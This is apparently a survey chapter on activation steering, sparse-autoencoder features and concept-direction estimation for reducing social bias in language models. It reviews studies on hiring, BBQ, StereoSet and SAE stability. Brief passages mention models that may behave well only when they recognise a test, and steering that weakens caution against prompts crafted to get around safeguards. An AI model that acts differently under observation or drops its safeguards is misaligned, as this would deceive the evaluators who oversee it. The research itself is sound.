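The two experiments differed in other ways too. Karvonen and Marks used models with 12 to 27 billion parameters, while the other experiment used models with 2 and 3 billion. They also edited every layer and token, whereas distributed alignment search usually targets selected locations in the network. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time. The poor transfer was one reason Karvonen and Marks took their directions from synthetic scenarios and tested them on real résumés.

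No other team appears to have repeated their edit. Newer audits have only tested for bias, with different results. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models on more than 24,000 paired job postings each. OpenAI's models favoured White applicants by 2.1 points in 2023, favoured Black applicants by 0.6 points in 2024, and showed no detectable race gap in 2026. These gaps are far smaller than 12 points, but the prompts were different, and Karvonen and Marks found small changes in the prompt can create or remove a gap.

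The change of sign is a reason to prefer an affine edit to a fixed steering vector. A steering vector that makes a model less favourable to one group corrects a bias in favour of that group but worsens a bias against it, so the user has to know which bias the model has. The affine edit gives both groups the same score along the direction, whichever group the model favoured before.

### Steering on the BBQ benchmark

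Much of the other work measures bias with BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which Parrish and colleagues introduced in 2021. It has about 58,500 multiple-choice questions on nine kinds of social bias, including age, race and religion, and on two combinations of them. A typical question describes a 58-year-old and a 28-year-old who had a meeting planned, then asks who forgot about it. Half of the questions are ambiguous like this one, and the right answer is that there is not enough information. The other half include the missing fact, which makes one of the two people the right answer.

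For ambiguous questions, the bias score is

(1 − accuracy) × (2s − 1)

where s is the share of stereotypical answers among those that pick a person. Researchers usually multiply it by 100. A model that always says it can't tell scores 0. So does a model that picks one of the two people at random, although all its answers are wrong. The bias score therefore means little without the accuracy.

In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025) computed a separate steering vector for each of eight kinds of bias in Mistral 7B. For each bias, they used 300 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contained the same question, but one had a more stereotypical answer. They took the main direction of variation among the paired differences as the steering vector, and used separate validation questions to choose the layer and strength at which to apply it.

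On new BBQ questions, steering raised accuracy by an average of 12.8%, compared with 8.9% for an instruction to be fair and 6.2% for fine-tuning on the same data. Steering helped less on benchmarks that differed more from its training data. It gained 8.3% on CLEAR-Bias, which uses prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and 1% on StereoSet, which compares the probabilities of stereotypical and other sentences. Fine-tuning did better than steering on StereoSet. The steering strength that worked best on the BBQ validation questions also lowered accuracy on a sample of MMLU questions by 3.8%.

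Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *FairSteer*, added a detector so that the program steers the model only when it predicts a biased answer. The detector is a linear classifier that reads the activation just before the model answers. When it predicts bias, the program adds a steering vector, computed from only 110 pairs of prompts, at one middle layer. Li and colleagues also tested the vector without the detector, to separate the effect of the direction from the effect of choosing when to use it. Each cell gives the accuracy, then the bias score on ambiguous questions.

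| Model | No steering | Every input steered | Only flagged inputs steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 71.0%, 13.62 | 62.2%, 0.71 | 90.2%, 1.46 |
| Mistral-7B | 62.2%, 10.30 | 59.8%, 2.29 | 73.4%, 3.75 |
| Vicuna-7B | 41.3%, 6.78 | 55.5%, 0.29 | 65.4%, 1.47 |
| Llama2-13B | 48.6%, 5.86 | 52.8%, 0.05 | 74.0%, −0.82 |

Steering every input produced better bias scores than steering only flagged inputs for all four models. But compared with no steering, it lowered Llama3-8B's accuracy by almost 9 percentage points, while steering only flagged inputs raised it by 19 points.

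The way Li and colleagues built the vector probably explains the difference. In the example pair they give, the unbiased prompt ends with the answer "not enough information" and the biased one ends with the stereotypical person. Averaging the differences between such pairs gives a vector that mixes fairness with declining to choose. Adding it helps on ambiguous questions but pushes the model away from the right response on questions that contain the answer. With a detector, the same vector does less harm because it is added mostly where declining to choose is correct.

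The detector's results may somewhat overstate its performance. Li and colleagues built its training and validation data from 58,492 BBQ examples, which is the size of the whole benchmark, so many of the test questions were probably among them. They also trained it not to fire on MMLU questions, and MMLU accuracy fell by at most 0.4 points. But accuracy on two other knowledge tests also barely changed, so familiarity with MMLU isn't the only reason the losses were small. On UNQOVER, a different set of ambiguous questions, the method raised Llama3-8B's accuracy from 20.8% to 58.0%. On CrowS-Pairs, which measures whether a model finds stereotypical sentences more probable, the score moved only from 67.8 to 66.8, where 50 would mean no preference.

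### Finding a gender direction without labels

A researcher's labels may not match what a model associates with gender, so Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, used the model's own answers to sort the examples. They gave the model sentences describing people and asked for each person's gender. For each sentence they computed a disparity score, the probability of a female answer minus the probability of a male one. Sentences scoring above 0.05 formed the female set, those below −0.05 the male set, and the rest served as neutral examples.

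They then subtracted the neutral average from the activations and averaged each set, giving more weight to sentences with stronger scores. They scaled both averages to length one and took the difference as the gender direction. Compared with a plain difference of means, this method relies less on sentences where the model is uncertain, and it measures both genders relative to the neutral average.

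Cyberey and colleagues tested the weighted direction by removing it at a single layer in eight models and measuring the typical size of the disparity scores. In Mistral-Nemo-12B the score fell from 0.65 to 0.02, while removing the difference-of-means direction left it at 0.08. In Llama-3.1-8B the score fell from 0.65 to 0.32, compared with 0.60 for the difference of means. The weighted direction did better in six of the eight models, tied in one and did slightly worse in one. The published version, *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025), reports that the method also works for racial bias.

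The scores show good control over the models' answers about gender, but they are weaker evidence of fairness. Cyberey and colleagues replaced explicitly gendered words in only half of the data, so when a sentence contains "she", the correct answer "female" still counts towards the bias score. Part of the improvement therefore comes from the model losing the ability to report a gender that the text states. That loss would cause mistakes in translation, though it might be welcome in hiring.

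### Equal decisions with race information inside

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, used mortgage applications to test whether a model that already treats groups equally can still have bias to remove. They wrote 1,500 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typically Black or typically White, and asked Gemma-3 12B to approve or deny each one. The model approved 27.3% of the applications with White names and 27.1% of those with Black names.

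The average difference between the activations for paired applications grew from almost nothing in the first layer to a length of about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then dropped to about 8 in the last. To test whether this difference could affect decisions, Tripathy and Buckmann added it to the activations for 32 approved applications with White names. Adding it at the highest strength in layers 18 to 24 turned almost all of the approvals into denials. Shifting the activations for applications with Black names towards the White average had little effect, and neither shift turned many denials into approvals.

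The highest strength was 40 times the average difference that a name makes. Tripathy and Buckmann report that this difference is about 1% of the size of an activation, so the push was about 40% of the activation's size. The experiment shows that a very large push along the race direction can change decisions, but it doesn't show that the model's ordinary decisions depend on race.

As a control, Tripathy and Buckmann built vectors from pairs of names of the same race, and these changed far fewer decisions. This suggests that not just any difference between names has the same effect. But the same-race vectors were also much shorter, and the formula multiplies every vector by the same strength, so the control interventions were smaller. Scaling the vectors to the same length would have made the comparison cleaner.

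The pattern also varied between models. In Qwen2.5-14B, steering most affected applications with Black names, the reverse of the pattern in Gemma-3. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering made the output incoherent at the layers where it had any effect. Tripathy and Buckmann also searched the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild activations from a few active features, and found none that clearly represented race.

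Gemma-3 12B was also tested on hiring, where realistic details led it to favour Black applicants. In the mortgage test, steering it towards Black names led it to deny loans. These results don't contradict each other, because the tasks are different, but they suggest that the effect of steering in one task is a poor guide to which group a model will favour in another.

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, turned this kind of test into a way to audit models. They remove clues to gender or race from the prompt where they can, reset the activation to a neutral point, and move it in small steps between the two ends of the concept. The bias score is the slope of the model's answers over these steps. Before steering, they scale the vector to the range of signals found in ordinary text, so the pushes are less extreme than those in the mortgage test.

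Cyberey and colleagues' best evidence that their method finds real bias comes from credit scoring. When the prompt stated the applicant's gender, Llama-3.1-8B was only 0.7 points less likely to predict bad credit for women than for men. The steering test gave a difference of 5.1 points. They then left gender out of the prompt and used first names that belong almost entirely to one gender. The gap was 4.3 points, close to the steering result, so the ordinary audit had missed a bias that real applicants' names would trigger.

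The steering test agreed less well with behaviour when Cyberey and colleagues applied it to race. In one task, the model read a defendant's statement and decided whether to convict. They computed two race vectors from unrelated datasets, one of dialects and one of texts by people writing under different racial identities. For the three models where both vectors came from the same layer, the cosines between them were 0.68, 0.70 and 0.84, and the vectors produced similar bias scores. In Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, steering towards "Black" raised the conviction rate by 3.2 points with one vector and 2.7 with the other.

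But that model's conviction rate was 14.4 points lower when the prompt stated that the speaker was Black than when it stated that the speaker was White. All four models in this test showed the same reversal. This may be because training against overt racism makes models favor Black speakers when a prompt mentions race, but not when the signal is more subtle. The agreement between the two vectors is evidence of stability, but it doesn't show whether they predict how the model would treat an actual Black defendant.

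For the fourth model, a legal model called Saul-7B, the bias estimate depended heavily on the choice of vector. Its two vectors came from different layers and had a cosine similarity of 0.58. Both indicated bias in the same direction, but the estimate was 19.7 points with one and 4.6 points with the other.

### When a better bias score misleads

A bias score can improve even if the model's stereotypes stay the same. In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, Raedler, Li and colleagues (2025) compared steering in pretrained models, which have only learned to predict text, with steering in fine-tuned ones. Steering suppressed stereotypical answers in the pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated answers in the fine-tuned models. The overall scores did not show this difference.

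StereoSet shows how an overall score can do this. For each context it offers a stereotypical option, an anti-stereotypical one and an unrelated one that makes no sense. Its combined score is

L × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

where L is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a sensible option to the unrelated one, and S is the percentage in which it prefers the stereotype to its opposite. Suppose a model has S = 65 and L = 80, which gives a score of 56. If steering only makes it avoid unrelated options, so that L rises to 95, the score rises to 66.5. The model seems much less biased, yet it prefers the stereotype exactly as often as before.

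Raedler and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning confines activations to fewer directions, so unrelated behaviours overlap more and steering one also changes the others. This is still a hypothesis, but the problem concerns most practical uses because nearly all chat models in use are fine-tuned. The objection is strongest against results that consist of one combined score. It is weaker against the hiring test, in which Karvonen and Marks compared decisions that fine-tuned models made on identical résumés, although the jump in Gemma-3 12B's interview rate was also unintended.

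Steering behaviours unrelated to social bias can also have side effects. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how steering one behaviour affects others, using 67 behaviours in three open-weight models. Side effects were common and often one-way, so that steering one behaviour changed a second but steering the second did not change the first. The cosine between two steering vectors can't predict this asymmetry, because it is the same in either order. However, Ong and colleagues used the model's activations before any steering to forecast whether a side effect would be an increase or a decrease, and did so much more accurately than simple baselines. A developer could use such forecasts to decide which behaviours to test before deploying an edit.

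Some newer models show almost no bias on BBQ, which is a further problem for studies that rely on it. In *Acmite*, Lan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-4B had a gender bias score of only 0.14 on ambiguous BBQ questions, with 91.5% accuracy. Yet it preferred the stereotypical sentence in 67.5% of StereoSet cases and 57.5% of CrowS-Pairs cases, where 50% would be neutral. Lan and colleagues also tried DSO, a method that learns where and how to steer the model's internal parts. It left the StereoSet figure at 67.5% and slightly worsened the CrowS-Pairs figure, to 57.8%.

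## Steering with features found by sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces thousands or millions of directions from unlabelled activations, whereas the methods described so far start with a concept that a researcher has chosen. Researchers then try to work out what each SAE direction represents. In principle, SAEs suit debiasing because researchers don't have to guess in advance which concepts a model uses or collect examples of them.

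### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

An SAE is a small network with two parts. The encoder turns an activation h into a much longer list z, in which most numbers are zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild h from z:

z = σ(Eh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

The function σ sets weak entries to zero. Each entry of z is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of D is that feature's direction. The decoder therefore rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of a few directions. The linear representation hypothesis proposes the same kind of sum, but here the autoencoder has to learn the directions during training.

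Training reduces the squared distance between h and ĥ while keeping few features active, through either a penalty or a fixed limit. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) used 16,384 features for activations of only 512 numbers, and in one setting let 40 be active at a time. With so few features per activation, training favours directions that recur across many inputs, and these often match something a person can recognise, such as an object or a grammatical pattern. However, the training objective measures only how well the SAE rebuilds activations, so a feature can be useful for that without having any particular effect on the model's behaviour.

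Features don't come with labels, so researchers usually collect the texts that activate a feature most and ask a language model what those texts have in common. They then test whether the resulting label predicts when the feature is active. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested each label on 100 texts that activated the feature and 100 that did not. The average score was 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1.

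A high score for a feature's label doesn't show that the model uses the concept. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on an untrained copy of GPT-2 with random weights, and some of the labels still scored well.

### Turning a feature up or down

The simplest way to steer with a feature is to add a multiple of its direction d to the activation. Another way is clamping, which sets the feature's strength to a chosen value α. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, first compute the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild, h − ĥ. They replace the feature's current strength z with α, run the decoder and add the missing part back. Everything else cancels, so the new activation is

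h + (α − z)d

If the feature has a strength of 2 and the researcher sets it to 5, clamping adds 3d. Setting it to 0 adds −2d.

Clamping a feature to 0 differs from removing the activation's component along d. Clamping changes nothing when the feature is inactive, even if that component is large. When the feature is active, clamping may leave some of the component behind, because the encoder computes the feature's strength with its own vector, which can point in a different direction from d.

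### Twenty-nine features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was the first large test of this method on social bias. The company had already shown that turning up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge made Claude 3 Sonnet talk about the bridge. For the new study, researchers chose 29 features out of millions, with labels such as ageism, gender roles and political neutrality. They steered with each one and measured the model's answers to BBQ, questions about abortion and immigration, and two tests of general and medical knowledge.

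The steering factors tested ranged from −20 to 20. Between −5 and 5, the model kept most of its accuracy on the knowledge tests, but outside that range accuracy fell sharply. The usable range was about the same for all 29 features.

Raising the steering factor of a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10%. It also increased the age bias score by 13%, although the feature doesn't necessarily activate on texts about age. *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus, 2024) gives an example that may explain the first result. When asked to complete a sentence about a nurse, the model without steering wrote several versions, some with "she" and some with "he". At a factor of 5, it used only "she" and added that nursing has historically been a female-dominated field. The feature seems to make the model mention gender, which can lead it to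 a stereotypical answer.

On political questions, steering with a feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-abortion answers by 50%, as expected, but it also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%. Steering with a feature for immigrants taking jobs from native workers changed anti-immigration answers by only 3.9%.

Steering may not be the only cause of this spillover. Durmus also gave the model written instructions to hold certain views. When told to be generally against abortion, it chose anti-immigration answers 51.5% of the time, compared with 16.3% when told to generally support abortion rights. The model may have learned that these opinions often go together. But the pattern was inconsistent, since the model still chose anti-immigration answers 40.9% of the time when told to strongly support abortion rights.

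Two features, "neutrality and impartiality" and "multiple perspectives and balance", lowered bias in all nine BBQ categories. At a steering factor of 5, the multiple perspectives feature reduced the age bias score by 17% and the disability score by 7%, with little change in accuracy. The neutrality feature slightly lowered accuracy. Both features may have worked partly by making the model more likely to decline to choose an answer. Anthropic sampled only ten answers per question, so the smaller changes are uncertain.

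Anthropic concluded that the texts that activate a feature do not determine how the feature affects the output. A feature's label describes when the encoder activates it. Steering moves the model's activations along the feature's decoder direction, and the result depends on how later layers process the change.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE features with other methods on 500 concepts in two Gemma-2 models. The concepts came from existing labels of SAE features. The methods that needed training data had 144 examples per concept.

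The detection test used AUROC to measure how well each method recognised text containing the concept. For steering, a language model rated each response from 0 to 2 for use of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. Wu and colleagues combined the three ratings with a harmonic mean, which is 0 if any rating is 0.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
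| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Choosing SAE features with labelled examples greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse. The linear classifier detected concepts about as well as the difference of means, but its steering score was less than half as high. Anthropic's observation about a few features in Claude therefore holds across hundreds of concepts.

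Wu and colleagues attributed part of the poor SAE result to the labels, which tend to describe individual words and miss broader ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen tried better labels. They looked for features whose activity matched the topic tags users gave to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept at most the 50 best matches from each site. They also required a minimum "output score", which Arad and colleagues proposed in 2025 for selecting features by their effect on the output.

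On several sites, the selected features steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as the LoRA result in AxBench, but worse than prompting. The output score made only a modest difference, so most of the gain probably came from matching features to tags. This suggests that a close match between a feature's activity and a topic is useful evidence, though not proof, of the feature's effect.

The comparison is limited because AxBench required a feature for every concept on a fixed list, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only topics for which they had found a good match. Prompting also scored higher on their topics, which suggests the topics were easier. Someone trying to reduce a particular bias needs a feature for that bias, but the earlier mortgage study found no clear race feature in Gemma-3 12B.

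### Debiasing image search with the encoder

*Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* (Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues, 2025) used an SAE to reduce gender bias in CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in a shared space. People can use CLIP to search a photo collection with words. The paper measured bias as the KL divergence between the shares of men and women in the search results and their shares in the whole collection. The divergence is 0 when the shares match.

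The usual SAE method sets the gender features to zero and rebuilds the image's representation from the rest. On a collection of celebrity photographs, this raised the divergence from 0.114 with no edit to 0.260, so the results became more skewed.

Bărbălau and colleagues instead used the encoder's vectors. They selected the features whose scores differed most between labelled photographs of men and women, then trained a linear classifier on those scores. They used the classifier's weights to combine the features' encoder vectors into one direction, then removed that direction from each image's representation. The divergence fell to 0.079.

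This method is close to ordinary removal and amounts to one round of INLP in which the SAE limits the directions the classifier can use. Before σ is applied, a feature's score is a linear function of the image's representation, so a linear classifier on those scores is also a linear classifier on the representation, and the combined vector is that classifier's direction. The method also needs gender labels, so it loses the main advantage of an SAE.

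The 0.079 result included a step that adjusted the encoder vectors to protect other information. With this step, the AUROC for hair colour in the worst-performing group went from 0.755 to 0.752. Without it, the divergence fell further, to 0.035, but the AUROC dropped to 0.629. BendVLM, a method that doesn't use an SAE, reached a divergence of 0.019, and combining it with the SAE method lowered the divergence to 0.010.

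### Measuring off-target effects

The 2024 study found side effects because it tested every feature on several kinds of question. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) made this approach more systematic, using 17 datasets that cover seven areas, including bias, hallucination, social behaviour and reasoning. They tested five methods based on labelled examples rather than SAE features, but the same measurements could be used for SAE features.

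They call the overall side effect "entanglement". To compute it, they square the change in score on each dataset outside the target area, average the squares and take the square root. Squaring gives large changes more weight, so changes of 2, 2 and 10 points give an entanglement of 6, compared with an ordinary average of 4.7. Improvements count as well as losses, since both are unintended.

Steering had the largest side effects on social behaviour, such as flattering the user, and on moral and political judgements. Reasoning scores changed by less than 2% on average. Researchers often check for damage with a general test such as MMLU, but these results suggest it may miss the largest side effects. The effects also varied between models. Steering against one kind of hallucination moved Gemma-2-2B's political answers to the left and Llama-3.1-8B's to the right.

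Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, divide the question of side effects into three kinds of specificity:

- General specificity means that the model keeps its fluency and unrelated abilities.
- Control specificity means that it keeps behaviours closely related to the one being changed.
- Robust specificity means that it keeps those related behaviours when the inputs change, including when someone words them to cause a failure.

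An MMLU test checks the general specificity of a gender edit. Control specificity requires that the model still report a person's gender when the text states it. Some of the edits that Cyberey and colleagues tested appeared to prevent this. Robust specificity requires that the model also report stated gender in unfamiliar kinds of text.

Goyal and Daumé studied steering meant to stop models from refusing harmless requests. Most methods largely preserved the models' general abilities and their caution on ordinary harmful requests. But that caution weakened when harmful requests were written to get around it, even with steering designed to preserve it. Of the 12 earlier methods and benchmarks they reviewed, two had checked whether steering preserved related behaviors such as this caution (control specificity), and none had checked whether those behaviors held up when the inputs changed (robust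 specificity).

### Random control vectors

A change in behaviour after steering may come from the concept itself or simply from disturbing the model's activations. To help tell these apart, researchers can use random vectors as controls, adding them at the same layers and tokens as the concept direction and scaling them to the same length. If the concept direction changes the behaviour much more than the random vectors do, the disturbance alone is unlikely to explain the change.

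An auditor who suspects that a model behaves well only because it recognises a test might suppress a direction for "this is a test" and find that bad behaviour increases. That could confirm the suspicion, but a large enough push in any direction might also disrupt good behaviour. The auditor can check this by comparing the effect with those of 20 random directions. If the test direction were no different from the random ones, it would have a 1 in 21 chance, or about 5%, of producing the largest effect.

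Random directions can be too easy a comparison, because adding a direction that the model never uses may barely affect it. Unrelated SAE features, scaled to the same length, are a harder test.

### Predicting side effects before steering

Testing every feature in this way would take a lot of computation. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) asked whether simple measurements could identify the cleaner features beforehand. These predictions were for individual SAE features, unlike Ong and colleagues' forecasts for whole behaviours.

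Duan steered with 300 features in each of four models and measured whether each feature changed the model's output in a consistent direction across different texts, and how many features in a later layer it disturbed relative to the size of its effect on the output. For a small push of strength α along the direction d, a later feature changes by about α(g·d), where g is the direction it is most sensitive to. A direction that overlaps with many of these g vectors should therefore disturb many features.

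Measurements taken before steering predicted side effects better than a feature's frequency or typical strength did, but the best predictor varied by model. In GPT-2, it was how similar a feature's direction was to those of other features. In Llama-3.1-8B, the best predictor of disturbance was how strongly the direction directly affected the output words.

Duan then used the predictions to choose new features and tested them on new texts. In GPT-2, the features predicted to be clean had more consistent effects and disturbed fewer other features than those predicted to be messy. In Llama-3.1-8B, those predicted to be clean caused about a quarter less disturbance, but their effects were not significantly more consistent. Even these features in Llama had very different effects from one text to another. Ignoring sign, the cosine between a feature's effect on one text and its average effect was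 only 0.22, compared with 0.88 in the small model Pythia-70M.

### Different seeds produce different features

Training an SAE can lead to different solutions depending on the seed, the number that determines the SAE's random starting weights. The difference of means does not have this source of instability, because it always gives the same direction for the same examples.

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed. They paired the features of two SAEs to maximize the average cosine similarity, and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with about 32,000 features each, trained on Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. Two with 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Larger SAEs generally shared a smaller fraction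 of their features.

Some of the unshared features had accurate labels, so a single SAE can miss concepts that another would find. Shared features can also differ too much between SAEs to be useful for removal, because at a cosine of 0.7, removal would leave most of the group difference in place.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and used a looser test. They counted a feature as found again in another SAE if any decoder direction there had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the feature's own. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

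The unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and more often responded to surface details such as punctuation or parts of words. Switching off the stable features also changed the model's predictions much more, even though Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many unstable features to allow for the difference in frequency.

Unstable features can, however, reflect real structure in the data. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data in which 20 of the 100 true directions lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly but found different directions within the plane each time they were trained. Any two non-parallel vectors in a plane can be combined to describe every point in it, so the data do not determine which ones the SAE learns.

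Something similar seems to happen in GPT-2. The unstable features of different SAEs occupy much the same region of activation space, even though their directions differ. But the effective dimension of this region is about 60% of the dimension of the whole space, so removing all of it to be sure of erasing one concept would destroy much of the activation.

### Making features more repeatable

Longer training reduces the share of unstable features only up to a point. In the main GPT-2 experiment, the share levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens. The type of SAE matters more. An older type that penalises total feature strength had 0.3% unstable features, compared with 9.8% for the type that keeps only the 64 strongest features. But with about the same number of features active, the older type explained less of the variation in the activations (83%, compared with 89%).

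Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled features from several SAEs, kept those that recurred most often, and briefly trained the resulting SAE. It was more stable than an ordinary SAE and reconstructed activations nearly as well, but the method requires training several SAEs first.

Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on large weights. In Pythia-70M, this raised the share of active features that recurred across three seeds from under 2% to about 35%. The penalty also left only about 1,700 of the 16,384 features in use, so the smaller set may account for much of the benefit.

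Jedryszek and Crook also tested steering, and the success rate rose from 6.3% to 13.0%. But they left out 115 of the 300 features sampled from the new SAE because those features had no valid label. Counting them all as failures would have made the rate 8.0%, so the improvement is clearest for features that can be labelled.

A newer method, described in *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026), replaces the encoder with a search. An ordinary encoder estimates every feature's strength in one quick calculation, and its errors affect the directions that the decoder learns. The new method searches for the best combination of strengths for each activation before updating the directions. Across four small language and image models, the average cosine between matched features from different seeds was 0.84, which was 17.6% higher than the average of six existing methods but only 1.9% higher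 than the best of them. The search takes more computation, and the paper tested how well the features detected concepts but did not test steering.

They also compared stability with accuracy, using artificial data with known directions. Across methods and datasets, agreement between seeds had a correlation of 0.90 with recovery of the true directions. Agreement is therefore a useful sign of accuracy when activations are sums of a few fixed directions, as they were in this test, but real activations may not be.

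## How much the direction varies with the examples sampled

Even the difference of means, which has no random seed, gives a different direction when the examples change, as replacing a single film review showed. Collecting more examples reduces this variation. Concept examples are usually scarce, while reference examples are easy to collect. However, adding only reference examples can make a direction very repeatable while it is still far from accurate.

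### How the variance falls with more reference examples

Wenkmann and Garreau studied the usual situation in work on CAVs, where a researcher has a fixed set of concept examples, such as 50 labelled pictures of stripes, and draws N reference examples at random from a large collection. Each draw gives a slightly different CAV. Their main result is that the total variance of the CAV's entries across draws falls in proportion to 1/N, so ten times as many reference examples reduce it to a tenth.

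Variance is a squared distance, so the typical distance between an estimate and its limit falls only as 1/√N. Halving a small angular error therefore takes four times as many reference examples.

For the difference of means, the proof is short. The concept average is the same in every draw, so all the variation comes from the reference average. An average of N independent examples has 1/N of the variance of a single example, which makes the total

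tr(Σ)/N

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the reference activations and tr(Σ), its trace, is the sum of the variances of their entries. This formula is exact for every N.

Classifiers are harder to analyse because each reference example can affect where the boundary goes. For logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, Wenkmann and Garreau prove that the variation around the limit approaches a normal distribution whose variance shrinks as 1/N. They make four assumptions:

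- The reference activations surround the average concept activation, so that a fixed share of them lies beyond it in every direction.
- The classifier's constant term falls at a rate that matches the growing imbalance between the two sets.
- The CAV approaches a definite limit as N grows.
- Extreme activations are rare enough, which holds for any bounded or normal distribution.

The third assumption is the most important. The theorem gives how fast a CAV approaches its limit, but it assumes that the limit exists and doesn't show that the limit points along the concept. A further technical condition, which rules out rare but enormous errors, extends the result to variances. Wenkmann and Garreau prove similar results for the original TCAV software's default classifier, which minimises the hinge loss, and for a method that allows a curved boundary.

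### Tests on real models

Wenkmann and Garreau varied N from 10 to 300. At each value they computed 50 CAVs from separate random draws and measured the variance among them, then repeated the whole procedure ten times. They used four kinds of data:

- For images, the concepts were striped, zigzagged and dotted patterns, and the main model was the image classifier ResNet-50.
- For tables, a small network predicted from census data whether someone earned over $50,000, and the concepts were male and female.
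- For text, BERT and the small chat model SmolLM2 processed film reviews, and the concepts were sets of positive, negative and neutral adjectives.
- For images paired with text, the models were CLIP and LLaVA-1.5, with the same visual patterns as concepts.

They conclude that the variance falls roughly as 1/N in all of these settings. However, their fitted curves have the form a/N + b, where b is the variance that remains however many reference examples are used, and b differs greatly between methods. The table uses their curves for one middle layer of ResNet-50.

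| Method | Fitted variance | At N = 10 | At N = 300 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 7.24/N + 0.011 | 0.73 | 0.035 | 21-fold |
| Logistic regression | 7.71/N + 0.100 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 7-fold |
| Hinge-loss classifier | 3.01/N + 0.488 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 1.6-fold |

If variance were proportional to 1/N, it would fall 30-fold over this range. The difference of means comes close to that, but the hinge-loss classifier hardly improves. One possible cause is randomness in training the classifier, which more reference examples may not reduce. Comparing the reductions is fairer than comparing the variances themselves, which also depend on the length of each method's vectors.

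The variance also depended on the layer, the scaling of the activations and the strength of regularisation (a penalty on large classifier weights). Stronger regularisation made the CAVs more stable. A set of reference examples large enough for one model and layer may therefore be too small for another.

### Why TCAV scores can stay noisy

A picture's sensitivity is how much a tiny step along the CAV changes the network's score for the picture's class. The variance of a sensitivity across draws falls as 1/N, like the variance of the CAV, but the TCAV score depends only on whether each sensitivity is positive.

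Suppose there are 100 zebra pictures. With the limiting CAV, 60 have clearly positive sensitivities, 20 have clearly negative ones, and 20 have sensitivities of exactly zero. More reference examples shrink the errors in those last 20 sensitivities, but each error is still about as likely to be positive as negative. If the 20 pictures are similar, an error in the CAV shifts all their sensitivities in the same direction, so the score jumps between 0.6 and 0.8 however many reference examples are used. Pictures whose sensitivities are close to zero but not exactly zero eventually settle on one sign, though this may take far more reference examples than anyone uses.

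Wenkmann and Garreau give this explanation for a plateau they saw in many experiments. At one BERT layer, their fitted curve for logistic regression levels off at a variance of 0.0226, which is a standard deviation of 0.15. A score that averages 0.65 would then often come out near 0.5 or 0.8. At the ResNet-50 layer in the table, the standard deviation levels off at about 0.04.

Inputs near zero may explain only part of the remaining noise in the scores. Some of it probably comes from the logistic-regression CAVs, whose own variance also levels off. When the CAVs are computed with the difference of means instead, the fitted curve for the same BERT layer has almost no plateau.

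### One recommendation for scores and another for directions

Wenkmann and Garreau recommend stabilizing TCAV scores by averaging them over several independent runs, each with a modest number of reference examples. The average of s independent runs has 1/s of the variance of a single run, even when the score from a single run has stopped improving. In one experiment, the average score became steadier as they divided 2,000 reference images into more sets.

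For debiasing or steering, which use the direction itself, they recommend computing a single difference of means with as many reference examples as possible. Splitting the reference examples into equal sets and averaging the differences of means doesn't help, because if the concept examples stay the same, the result is exactly the same vector as pooling the sets.

The difference of means has other advantages. Schmalwasser and colleagues (2025) found it about 46 times faster on average than logistic regression, and *Navigating Neural Space* shows that signals unrelated to the concept can distort a classifier's direction.

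Wenkmann and Garreau did not test debiasing or steering, so the recommendation for those uses is based on stability alone. Their results show how to get a repeatable direction, which may or may not be useful.

### An earlier attempt to stabilise CAVs

In *Adversarial TCAV*, Soni, Shah and colleagues (2020) tried to make the method less dependent on the choice of reference examples. They used CAVs to search for pictures, for example finding cats with a CAV for "tail", and measured recall, the share of relevant pictures found. In the image classifier VGG16, recall for the cat search ranged from 18% to 86% across 50 random seeds.

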